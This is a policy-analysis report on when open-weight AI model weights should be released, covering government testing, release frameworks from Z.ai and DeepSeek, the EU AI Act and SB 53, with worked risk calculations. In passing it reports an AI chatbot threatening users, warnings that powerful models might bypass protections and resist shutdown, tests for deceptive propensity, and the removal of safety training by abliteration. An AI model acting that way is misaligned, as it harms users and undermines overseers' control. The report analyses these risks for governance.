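Part of the evidence collection continued at CAISI. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had curbed the testing unit. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built the test with the centre and ran it on about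 30 frontier models. The best scored about 67%, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. A test like this could become one of NTIA's indicators, but it would still need a threshold and a planned response.

The rest of the plan is harder to find in current policy. In June 2026 Trump ordered a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. This is voluntary, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Roll Call (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley supported the order but wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring.

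In August the White House finalised its cybersecurity tests. An official did not immediately disclose what metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

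Open-weight models from American companies are exempt from the review, according to an August report by Hess (2026), *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. The same week, officials told AI companies that they were considering including these models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. The White House had also not ruled out separate action on open models from China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

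The exemption would be defensible under NTIA's reasoning if officials used their tests of closed models to predict what open ones will soon be able to do. But NTIA also wanted some open-weight models tested before release. If the thresholds stay secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether they exist or whether a model has crossed one.

### Whether demands for evidence delay action

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy. They argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers commit to far-reaching measures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill, the same year.

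Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can prevent people from getting the evidence it requires. They argue first that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can easily measure, so benchmark scores get more attention than slow effects on society. Many academics also receive money from the companies that regulation would affect.

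A record of success can mislead in a similar way. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes are weak evidence of a low failure rate, because even if each launch had a 28% chance of failing, nine in a row would succeed about one time in 20.

They also argue that industries facing regulation have used calls for more evidence to gain time, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". They complain that the 2024 article did not disclose the AI business interests of five of its 17 authors.

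Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. For Heron, a substantive rule might be "publish no model that solves more than 40 of these tasks", and a process rule might be "test the model and publish the score before release". Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence.

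"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 regulatory measures that would help produce evidence about AI risks, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It calls for compulsory documentation partly because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that could later count against them in court.

Bommasani and his co-authors, joined by three more researchers, published a longer statement in July 2025. They accepted much of the criticism, cited Casper and colleagues, mentioned the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as a warning, and listed their own business ties. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, track harms afterwards, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They still gave priority to measures with good evidence behind them, such as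 fixing weak cybersecurity. They also recommended agreeing in advance on how to respond to a given finding, since people can agree on that even if they disagree about whether the finding will ever appear.

After that, little disagreement remained about rules that produce evidence, but people still disagreed about restrictions based on thin evidence. The historical examples do not settle this, because Casper and colleagues chose tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and the danger was real in all four. Working out how often a demand for evidence delays a necessary measure would also require counting false alarms.

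The evidence may also overstate the risks, because closed-weight companies gain when a rival's open model looks dangerous, and AI risk researchers spend their time looking for risks. Selective disclosure is less of a problem with open weights because outsiders can test the models themselves.

Process rules can burden open-weight developers. The 15 measures include regular reports on how people use a model and documentation of any procedures for shutting it down. An open-weight developer can write that it has no way to monitor or shut down other people's copies, but a regulator who expects more has in effect banned open weights. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules lead to restrictions only if the information they produce persuades somebody to impose restrictions. That is true of a rule that only requires a report, but a rule that developers can satisfy only by keeping the weights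 private already restricts release.

### A worked decision

In this invented example, all amounts are in millions of dollars. Releasing a model brings benefits of $B = 100$. If the model is dangerous, its release also causes a loss of $L = 5{,}000$. The probability that it is dangerous is $p$. A test catches a share $s = 0.7$ of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share $f = 0.1$ of harmless ones. Testing, including the resulting delay, costs $c = 5$. The developer releases the model if it passes and withholds it if it fails.

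Compared with immediate release, the test helps when it catches a dangerous model, because that avoids the loss $L$ at the price of the benefits $B$. It does harm when it flags a harmless model and the benefits go to waste. It costs $c$ either way. Testing first is therefore better when

$$p\,s\,(L - B) > (1 - p)\,f\,B + c$$

With these numbers, the left side is $3{,}430p$ and the right side is $15 - 10p$, so testing is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds about 0.44%, or one chance in 230.

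The developer could also withhold the model without testing it, which gains and loses nothing. Testing first is worth

$$(1-p)(1-f)B - p(1-s)(L-B) - c = 85 - 1{,}560p$$

on average, which is positive until $p$ reaches about 5.4%. Above that, withholding the model is better than relying on the test, because the test misses three dangerous models in ten. So it is best to release the model untested below 0.44%, test it between 0.44% and 5.4%, and withhold it above 5.4%. The table changes one input at a time.

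| Changed input | Testing beats immediate release above | Withholding beats testing above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44% | 5.4% |
| Loss of 500 instead of 5,000 | 5.2% | 40% |
| Loss of 50,000 instead of 5,000 | 0.04% | 0.56% |
| Benefits of 1,000 instead of 100 | 3.6% | 43% |
| Test catches 20% instead of 70% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| False alarms of 40% instead of 10% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Cost of 50 instead of 5 | 1.7% | 2.6% |

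Much of the dispute about the burden of proof is about these inputs. The AI Frontiers essayist thinks that $p$ is low, that defences elsewhere reduce $L$, and that $B$ is large because openness prevents dependence on a few companies. Özcan and colleagues expect $p$ to rise as models improve, and they think $L$ is large because nobody can recall the weights.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of extra paperwork practically negligible, and the AI Frontiers essayist agrees that testing and documentation are relatively straightforward. The essayist objects mainly to licensing and uncertain liability, which cost far more than testing. A cost that a large company would not notice could also stop a small developer from releasing anything.

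Fewer people argue about $s$, the share of dangerous models the test catches, though it matters a lot. If $s$ were below about 15%, the test would not be worth running at any value of $p$. A test of whether the published version refuses requests could easily be that bad. Making a test stricter usually raises both $s$ and the false alarm rate $f$.

Some people would reject the calculation. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that estimating the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful because there is no past data to check the estimates against. The same objection applies to $p$ for a new kind of attack. But the decision doesn't require an exact figure, since someone who says 1% and someone who says 5% should both want the test. The calculation is much less helpful when one informed person says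 0.1% and another says 10%.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose $p$ is 1% and the model fails the test. The chance that it is dangerous rises to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.7}{0.01 \times 0.7 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 6.6\%$$

In this example, the model is still 93% likely to be harmless, so a rule that requires confident evidence of harm before any restriction would allow its release. Yet releasing it would cause an average loss of $330 million for a benefit of $100 million. Because the possible loss is 50 times the benefit, any chance of danger above 2% is enough to justify withholding the model.

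A demand for proof of safety would be just as hard to defend. If the model passes the test, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 0.34%. The expected loss is then $17 million, well below the benefit, so the developer should release it. A regulator that insisted on certainty could never approve a model. "Credible evidence of safety" makes sense only as evidence that the remaining risk is small compared with the benefits.

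### When irreversibility favours waiting

The permanence of a release is a good reason for an unsure developer to wait, as people often argue, but only if waiting brings information that could change the decision.

Suppose again that $p$ is 1%, so that releasing the model now is worth $50 million on average. Waiting a few months costs its users $20 million. If nobody learns anything in that time, the developer faces the same decision as before and has wasted the $20 million. If the developer learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, it can release a harmless model and withhold a dangerous one, which is worth $79 million after subtracting the cost of the wait. If $q$ is the chance of learning the truth, waiting is better when

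$$49q > 20$$

or when $q$ is above about 41%.

The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when someone plans to use the time to learn something. A developer could offer the model as a hosted service and watch for misuse, give outside testers the weights, or see what attackers do with a closed model of similar ability. The argument is weakest for an open-ended ban without research, which could even reduce what people learn, as NTIA warned. Such a ban might still be right if $p$ were high enough, but then the expected harm would justify it and irreversibility would add little to the case.

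Withholding a model can also have lasting effects. If open-weight companies go out of business while waiting for permission to publish, they will not recover quickly once it is granted. That is a reason to keep waits short, though rebuilding a company is easier than recalling a model from thousands of computers.

### If others will release anyway

Even a delay that yields information may achieve little if someone else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories "the global default" for open-weight AI. An American rule cannot keep their models private. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. NTIA likewise thought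 restrictions would depend heavily on international agreement.

If there is a 90% chance that someone else will soon release an equivalent model, withholding this one prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. But releasing it also provides only a tenth of the expected benefits, since people would probably have had the other model. Reducing both raises the point at which testing becomes worthwhile from 0.44% to about 1.7%. Reducing only the harm, and leaving the benefits at $100 million, raises it to 5.2%. So people who argue that others will release anyway should apply the same discount to the benefits, or explain why the benefits depend on who publishes.

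The Manhattan Institute argues that an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models would have value even if it were no more capable, because Chinese developers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. It proposes that American laboratories release open-weight models on a predictable schedule, in exchange for legal protection when they cooperate on security. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Developers who expect others to release models would then have a reason to finish tests quickly, but they would still have to supply the evidence.

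Özcan and colleagues see the same rivalry as a reason for common standards. They give an example of one company withholding a model while another releases something similar. Anthropic had warned that its model, Claude Opus 4, might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published R1, which outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. However, Anthropic withheld only the weights of Opus 4 and launched the model as a hosted service. General benchmarks also do not measure help with weapons, so the example does not show that R1 was as dangerous. Showing that would have required running the same weapons-related tests on both models, with R1's safeguards removed.

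## Release rules set by developers and by governments

By December 2026, several developers and governments had written rules for when a developer should publish a model's weights. Some of these rules are law, some are promises that a company can withdraw, and some are proposals that nobody has to follow. A complete rule specifies what triggers it, what evidence is required, who judges that evidence, and what happens as a result. Most existing rules are vague about at least one of these.

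### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability. The decision was voluntary and covered only that model. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai planned to publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

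According to the November framework by Tse and colleagues, three of whom represent Z.ai, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened its API. It published the weights after completing its evaluations and preparations.

Z.ai judged its own evidence. It published hacking scores that nobody had independently verified at the time, and gave an approximate release date. Baptista and Chen mention no result that would have stopped the release, so outsiders could not check whether the model had met a standard for release.

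The company described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to refuse malicious tasks. It also reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusal training, and Anthropic's researchers later used abliteration to remove most of it. The delay was probably more useful for giving defenders a head start. Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects and to let their maintainers use the model for defensive work.

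A licence would not have added much protection. Z.ai had published earlier models, including GLM-4.5, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the work and does not forbid harmful uses. DeepSeek used the same licence for R1. Stricter terms tend to get lost as a model spreads, because people who upload modified versions do not reliably keep them, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite.

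### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy is also voluntary, but it applies to all the company's future models. The policy is a marked change from 2025. That September, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company had tested its models internally for severe risks but had not announced the results. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the model's documentation.

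On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its new rules, which cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company compares each new model with existing ones separately in each area and assigns it one of three levels.

| Level | Trigger | Condition for publishing the weights |
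|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | As good as the best open-weight model or better, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis showing a sufficient safety margin, with an internal record, and committee approval |

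A red line marks a risk DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L2, the company also considers publishing in stages, according to *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

An internal ethics committee at DeepSeek judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). The committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, safety, law, policy and product, and it invites outside experts when necessary. If it finds the risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). As of early December, the company had not used the policy to close any particular model.

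DeepSeek writes that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but more often through which channel and on what conditions, according to the translation in Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Tse and colleagues had written nearly the same sentence a month earlier, so DeepSeek may have drawn on their framework.

Comparing models area by area is a good idea. GLM-5.3 was much closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, and a rule based on an overall ranking could have missed this.

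But the choice of benchmark can still decide the level. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but only 54.4% at building exploits, against 78.0%. If DeepSeek had made GLM-5.3 and used Mythos 5 to represent the frontier, the model would have been at L3 on the first test and L2 on the second. DeepSeek may also be unable to run its own tests on Mythos 5, because Anthropic gives it only to vetted organisations. It would then have to compare its results with scores that another company obtained with different tools and settings.

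### How large a safety margin is

How strict the condition at L3 is depends on what "sufficient" means. Suppose DeepSeek's red line for hacking is 50 solved tasks out of 100, and its new model solves 45. The committee could truthfully record a margin of five tasks. But with only 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 35% to 55%, so its true ability might already be past the line.

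A clearer rule would require the top of the range to stay below the red line. The model could then solve at most 40 tasks and still meet the rule. This would account only for random error, so the committee would have to leave more room for attacks that nobody had tried.

DeepSeek writes that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). Expert judgement is hard to avoid when there is little data on serious attacks. But the company chooses the red line, runs the tests, decides how much margin is enough and keeps the record internally, so outsiders cannot check any of these steps unless DeepSeek publishes them.

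Showing any margin may also become harder. Zhang writes that Anthropic, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods. If DeepSeek took its own condition seriously, it could have to keep the weights of a harmless L3 model private for lack of a good enough test.

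The policy requires DeepSeek to test models without the filters that protect its online service. This is clearly better than testing the chatbot, but much less demanding than a tampering evaluation, because the models keep their refusal training. None of the press accounts of the policy mentions hostile fine-tuning.

DeepSeek also tests a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. It distinguishes a model that is able to deceive people from one that is inclined to. This distinction matters for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Propensity tests are much less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can change a downloaded model's inclinations.

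刘 points out that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A company that wanted customers to pay for its best model could also keep the weights private and give safety as the reason. A published red-line analysis would help outsiders judge whether safety was the real reason.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta have promised

Many large developers have written what Zhang calls frontier safety policies, a practice that became established at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In these voluntary if-then commitments, a developer promises to add specified protections or withhold a model if the model crosses a capability threshold in an area such as biological weapons or hacking. Nearly all published policies have thresholds for these two areas. It is unclear whether the companies would keep these commitments under competitive pressure.

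The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before the company deploys a model at the High level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and its leadership decides. Few safeguards on an open-weight model withstand a determined attacker, so OpenAI would probably not have released gpt-oss if the fine-tuned version had reached High. OpenAI's study could therefore have changed the release decision, although outsiders could not see exactly where the threshold was.

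Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company prepares a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", and an internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release. The framework also recommends levels of protection against theft of the weights. Offering weights for download makes this protection impossible, so a model that needs it is a poor candidate for open release.

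Meta's policy of February 2025 applied the same rule to open and closed releases. Meta would restrict a model at the "high" risk level to a small research team until it had reduced the risk to "moderate", and would stop developing a model at the "critical" level. Tse and colleagues cite the second version of a newer policy, Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, as acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped. This makes it harder for a developer to justify a release by saying it will monitor the model and respond to what happens.

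### The November framework

The framework proposed by Tse and colleagues is not binding on developers, including Z.ai, which helped write it. It bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed-weight models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model at the same level needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance, and one well below that level needs only simpler evaluation and self-governance by the developer and the open-source community.

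These categories don't clearly cover a model four months behind the frontier, which is neither level with it nor obviously "well below" it. The best open-weight models have recently been about that far behind. The demand for continuous monitoring is also hard to meet, as Tse and colleagues recognise. They suggest indirect signals, such as abuse of similar hosted models and tests of modified versions that people post publicly. These can reveal kinds of misuse, but not how much occurs on private computers.

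A second part of the framework decides what happens to the model. Assessors place it in one of three zones according to the risk that remains after mitigation:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions, so the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with protective measures by the developer and by hosting platforms. The developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, for example by offering it as a hosted service while still evaluating the weights.
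- In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line and the developer suspends the release.

The assessors judge the model's abilities together with the range of possible attackers, where people will use the model, and how well society can withstand the harm. They have no formula for combining these factors, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues also advise retesting whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the later training, the tools or the form of release. That advice would have applied to GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and gained its new hacking skills from further training.

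DeepSeek includes loss of control among its four areas, while Tse and colleagues leave it out of their November list of risks that open release makes worse. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk of loss of control compared with a closed release, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. Both choices are defensible because DeepSeek uses its levels to screen a model for danger from any source, whereas Tse and colleagues list only the risks that openness increases.

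GLM-5.3 is a hard case for the framework. Tse and colleagues use it as an example of a well-staged release, but they also write that the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training. Anthropic's copy of GLM-5.3 kept very little of its safety training. Staging usefully let partners examine the model first, but it did not solve the framework's central problem.

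### Heron under both rules

Heron solves 31 of 100 hacking tasks in the form its developer intends to publish, and 38 after $1 million of hostile fine-tuning. The best open-weight model solves 29, and the best closed-weight model solves 44 without its safeguards. Suppose Heron is weaker than the best open-weight model in DeepSeek's other three areas.

Under DeepSeek's policy, Heron is at L2 solely because of its hacking ability. The committee would have to analyse it against the red lines and approve the release. The November framework sets no numerical lines, so this example assumes that the assessors treat 35 tasks as an early warning and 50 as a red line. The unmodified model would be in the green zone, but the framework requires a worst-case test, and Heron's score of 38 on that test puts it in the yellow zone. Both rules would then allow a staged release that ends with the publication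 of the weights.

Their outcomes differ more when the circumstances change.

| Change | DeepSeek's policy | November framework |
|---|---|---|
| None | L2, committee approval | Yellow, restricted or staged release |
| A rival first publishes an open-weight model that solves 40 tasks | L1, ordinary assessments | Probably still yellow, with less marginal risk |
| The best closed-weight model solves only 30 tasks | L3, documented safety margin | Still yellow, with the most intensive tests and an outside audit |
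| Fine-tuning raises Heron's score to 52 | Still L2 if DeepSeek compares unmodified models | Red, release suspended |

DeepSeek's levels mostly measure how a model ranks against others, so a model's level can change without any change to the model itself. Heron drops from L2 to L1 when a rival publishes a better model, which means the least cautious developer can relax the rule for DeepSeek. Similarly, the release of a new closed-weight model can move a model from L3 to L2.

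The red-line analysis is supposed to measure danger in absolute terms, but it is compulsory only from L2 upwards, so Heron would skip it in the second row. In the last row, a careful committee might still notice the danger during the analysis if it considered modified versions.

Random error also affects the levels. If Heron and the best open-weight model were equally good, each solving 30% of such tasks on average, Heron would score lower by chance in about 47% of comparisons and so qualify for L1. Requiring L1 in all four areas makes this mistake less likely. It would happen only about 5% of the time if the two models were equally good in every area and the tests were independent and equally noisy. DeepSeek could address the problem directly by treating close results as L2.

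Zhang's taxonomy, also a proposal, would help with both rules by making assessors describe the attacker before testing. The relevant score is 31 for an ordinary user who does not modify the model and 38 for a professional team with $1 million. Zhang compares describing the attacker first to medical trials, where researchers register their analysis in advance so that they cannot adjust it to the results. The taxonomy contains no trigger or consequence, and Zhang leaves staged release and the acceptable level of risk to later work, so a developer would still need a rule such as DeepSeek's to decide how to act on the result.

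### What governments require

Zhang concludes that governments have mostly required developers to disclose how they address these risks, without prescribing particular technical measures. As of late 2026, the main measures differ greatly in legal force.

| Measure | Status | Trigger | Evidence required | Judge | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | More than $10^{25}$ training operations, or designation by the European Commission | Evaluations, adversarial tests, risk assessments, incident reports | The developer, supervised by the Commission's AI Office | Orders to reduce risk or withdraw the model, and fines |
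| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | More than $10^{26}$ training operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | The developer, with the state's attorney general enforcing the law | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary, known mainly from press reports | Not public as of September | Early access for government testers | The US government | Nothing binding |
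| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Official guidance, September 2026 | No fixed threshold for open weights | Disclosure of risks and prohibited uses | Developers and open-source communities | Nothing automatic |

None of the four flatly forbids publishing a model's weights. The two laws mainly regulate process, although the EU can go further in individual cases.

### How far the EU's open-source exemption reaches

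The AI Act has a narrow exemption for open-source models. Their developers do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

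A model also does not count as open-source under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines if its licence restricts who may use it, for example by limiting the number of users. Meta's Llama licence requires very large companies to request separate permission, so Llama models would not qualify even though anyone can download them.

Tse and colleagues list the duties for open models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. The first two can produce evidence before release. Cybersecurity prevents thieves from publishing the model early, but the weights no longer need protection from theft once the developer has published them. A developer can report only the incidents it learns about.

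Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and the Code's safety chapter covers the duties on systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the Code in 2025, and Meta refused. Mistral, a French developer of many open-weight models, thereby committed to a process for assessing its most capable models, including any it wants to publish. Meta has the same legal duties but has to show in some other way that it meets them.

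The main weakness is the trigger. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total was

$$2.1 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

or roughly a third of the EU threshold. On this estimate, the law would not automatically have treated gpt-oss as a systemic risk, although OpenAI thought the danger serious enough for a worst-case study. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach, but somebody first has to notice it. For a model whose weights are about to become public, designation could easily come too late.

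Computing power is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training ends, but it is only loosely related to dangerous skills. Z.ai greatly improved its base model's hacking ability through further training, which may have changed the total amount of computing much less. A better rule might use computing power to decide who must run a short set of tests, and the results to decide who must do more.

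The Act's rules also work poorly for modified copies. Someone who significantly modifies a model can become its legal provider and take on a provider's duties. The rough test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person most likely to make the model more dangerous would usually fall outside these duties, although other laws might still apply.

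### The United States

CAISI, now CAISSI, can test a model and publish the results, but it cannot order a developer to submit a model or withhold it from release. It can test Chinese models without their developers' cooperation by using public weights or a developer's hosted service, so it gets most of its evidence about them after release.

The White House framework does not fill the gap, because it is voluntary and, according to the August press reports, exempted American open-weight models. Separate action on Chinese models was only a reported possibility, so it imposed no requirements on developers.

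Export controls have so far largely excluded published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Controls on chips can slow the training of a future Chinese model, but at most they make a model that people have already downloaded more expensive to run at scale.

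SB 53 gives voluntary rules some force by requiring large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and allowing California to fine those that don't follow them. If OpenAI or Google wrote that it would not publish weights above a certain threshold and then released them anyway, it could face a fine. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The threat of a fine gives companies some reason to promise little, but the publication requirement prevents them from abandoning a promise silently.

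SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading model costs. Bad publicity or the risk of losing business customers might matter more to a large developer. SB 53 has no general exemption for open weights, so a developer that meets its thresholds has the same duties whether or not it publishes the model's weights.

### China's position

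Chinese officials have become more worried about open weights but have not turned against them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control in the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework comes from TC260, China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses.

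The third version followed in September 2026. Actualno reports that this version was the first to warn that the most powerful models might bypass their protections and resist being shut down. Actualno also describes DeepSeek's policy as a direct result of the new attitude, which is plausible but hard to verify. Z.ai's delay came a month before the third version, so at least some developers were already moving in this direction.

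Binding Chinese rules have mostly covered online services offered to the public inside China. A company that releases weights on an international platform has therefore faced less regulation under them than one that runs a chatbot at home. This is odd as a way to limit misuse, because an operator can still correct its chatbot after launch but can't correct weights that others have downloaded.

Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that nine leading Chinese AI companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of the 857 models it examined, or about 31. Many of the others may have been too weak to need expensive tests, and some companies test without publishing. Still, if DeepSeek published a red-line analysis with each model at L2 or L3, outsiders would learn more from a few releases than they have from most of the 857.

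### Foreign developers and copies already downloaded

The Chinese government is best placed to stop Z.ai or DeepSeek from publishing a model, because the companies and their staff are in China. The EU's rules also cover foreign developers that put a model on the European market. A company that wants European customers has a reason to comply, since the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine is much weaker against a company that has no European business and is willing to do without any.

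California would also have difficulty enforcing SB 53 against foreign developers. The law doesn't exempt them, but the attorney general would have to show that a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou exceeded the thresholds for computing power and revenue, and then collect the fine. DeepSeek's own policy is even harder to enforce from outside, because only DeepSeek can decide that the committee should have rejected a release.

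Once a model is public, the most useful targets for regulation are the companies that distribute and host it. Tse and colleagues name Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope as places where oversight can happen. A platform can remove a model, check who uploads modified versions, or require a warning. A hosting company can also identify its customers and look for abuse.

If a dangerous model were as popular as gpt-oss-120b, with about 100,000 downloads a day, an order that took a week to reach the platform would come after about 700,000 downloads. Many of those would be repeat or automated, but a determined attacker needs only one copy.

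Investigators may be able to identify some copies later. Tse and colleagues describe methods for tracing a modified model to its base model and for marking the weights so that copies remain recognisable. Someone with enough skill can defeat both methods. Even if investigators identify a copy, it is still unsettled who is legally responsible when one person publishes a model, another strips its safeguards and a third uses it in an attack.

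A release rule no longer affects a private copy. The police can prosecute the person who uses it for fraud or hacking, and a court can order the seizure of a particular computer, but someone has to find that person first. Tse and colleagues therefore say that if a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the rest of society has to respond. In Heron's case, this would mean repairing the software that Heron can attack.

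## Effects on research and industry

Release rules affect developers' decisions long before a model is released. A company that expects an expensive test, a long wait or legal trouble may design a different model, publish it sooner, or keep the weights private and sell access. No major government has yet required proof of safety before open-weight releases, so there is little direct data on how a strict standard would change developers' behaviour. Claims about these effects rest mostly on individual cases and arguments about incentives.

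### Costs, queues and the choice to keep weights private

A tampering evaluation costs roughly the same for a large developer as for a small one. A $1 million evaluation adds 0.3% to the cost of a $300 million model but makes a $200,000 model six times as expensive. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that mandatory testing would therefore favour the largest companies over small developers and research groups. This is an argument rather than an empirical finding, and it depends on who has to run the test. California's SB 53 avoids much of the problem by placing its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

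The cost would be far higher if every modified copy needed its own test. The Manhattan Institute cites a count of 151,448 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Even at $10,000 per test, testing them all would cost about $1.5 billion. A workable rule has to require a test of the original model that accounts for later modifications, as a tampering evaluation does.

Delay hurts developers because a newer open-weight model soon overtakes the best one. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and in July testers found Kimi K3 better at hacking. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which shows that a developer can accept a short wait, but a three-month wait could take up most of the period when a model is the best open-weight model available.

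A shortage of testers would lengthen the wait. RAND's reviewers found 37 families of open-weight models released in 16 months, or about 28 a year. If a team needs four weeks per model, an agency with two teams could test 26 a year and would fall further behind every year. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. If the centre spent all of that on testing 28 families, it would have about $540,000 for each.

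A deadline for pre-release testing keeps a queue from delaying releases, but it weakens the testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if testing ran past the deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish in time. The institute counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and testing their models would be much easier than testing all 28 model families. CAISI's budget is known, but the effect of a queue on developers is still a prediction.

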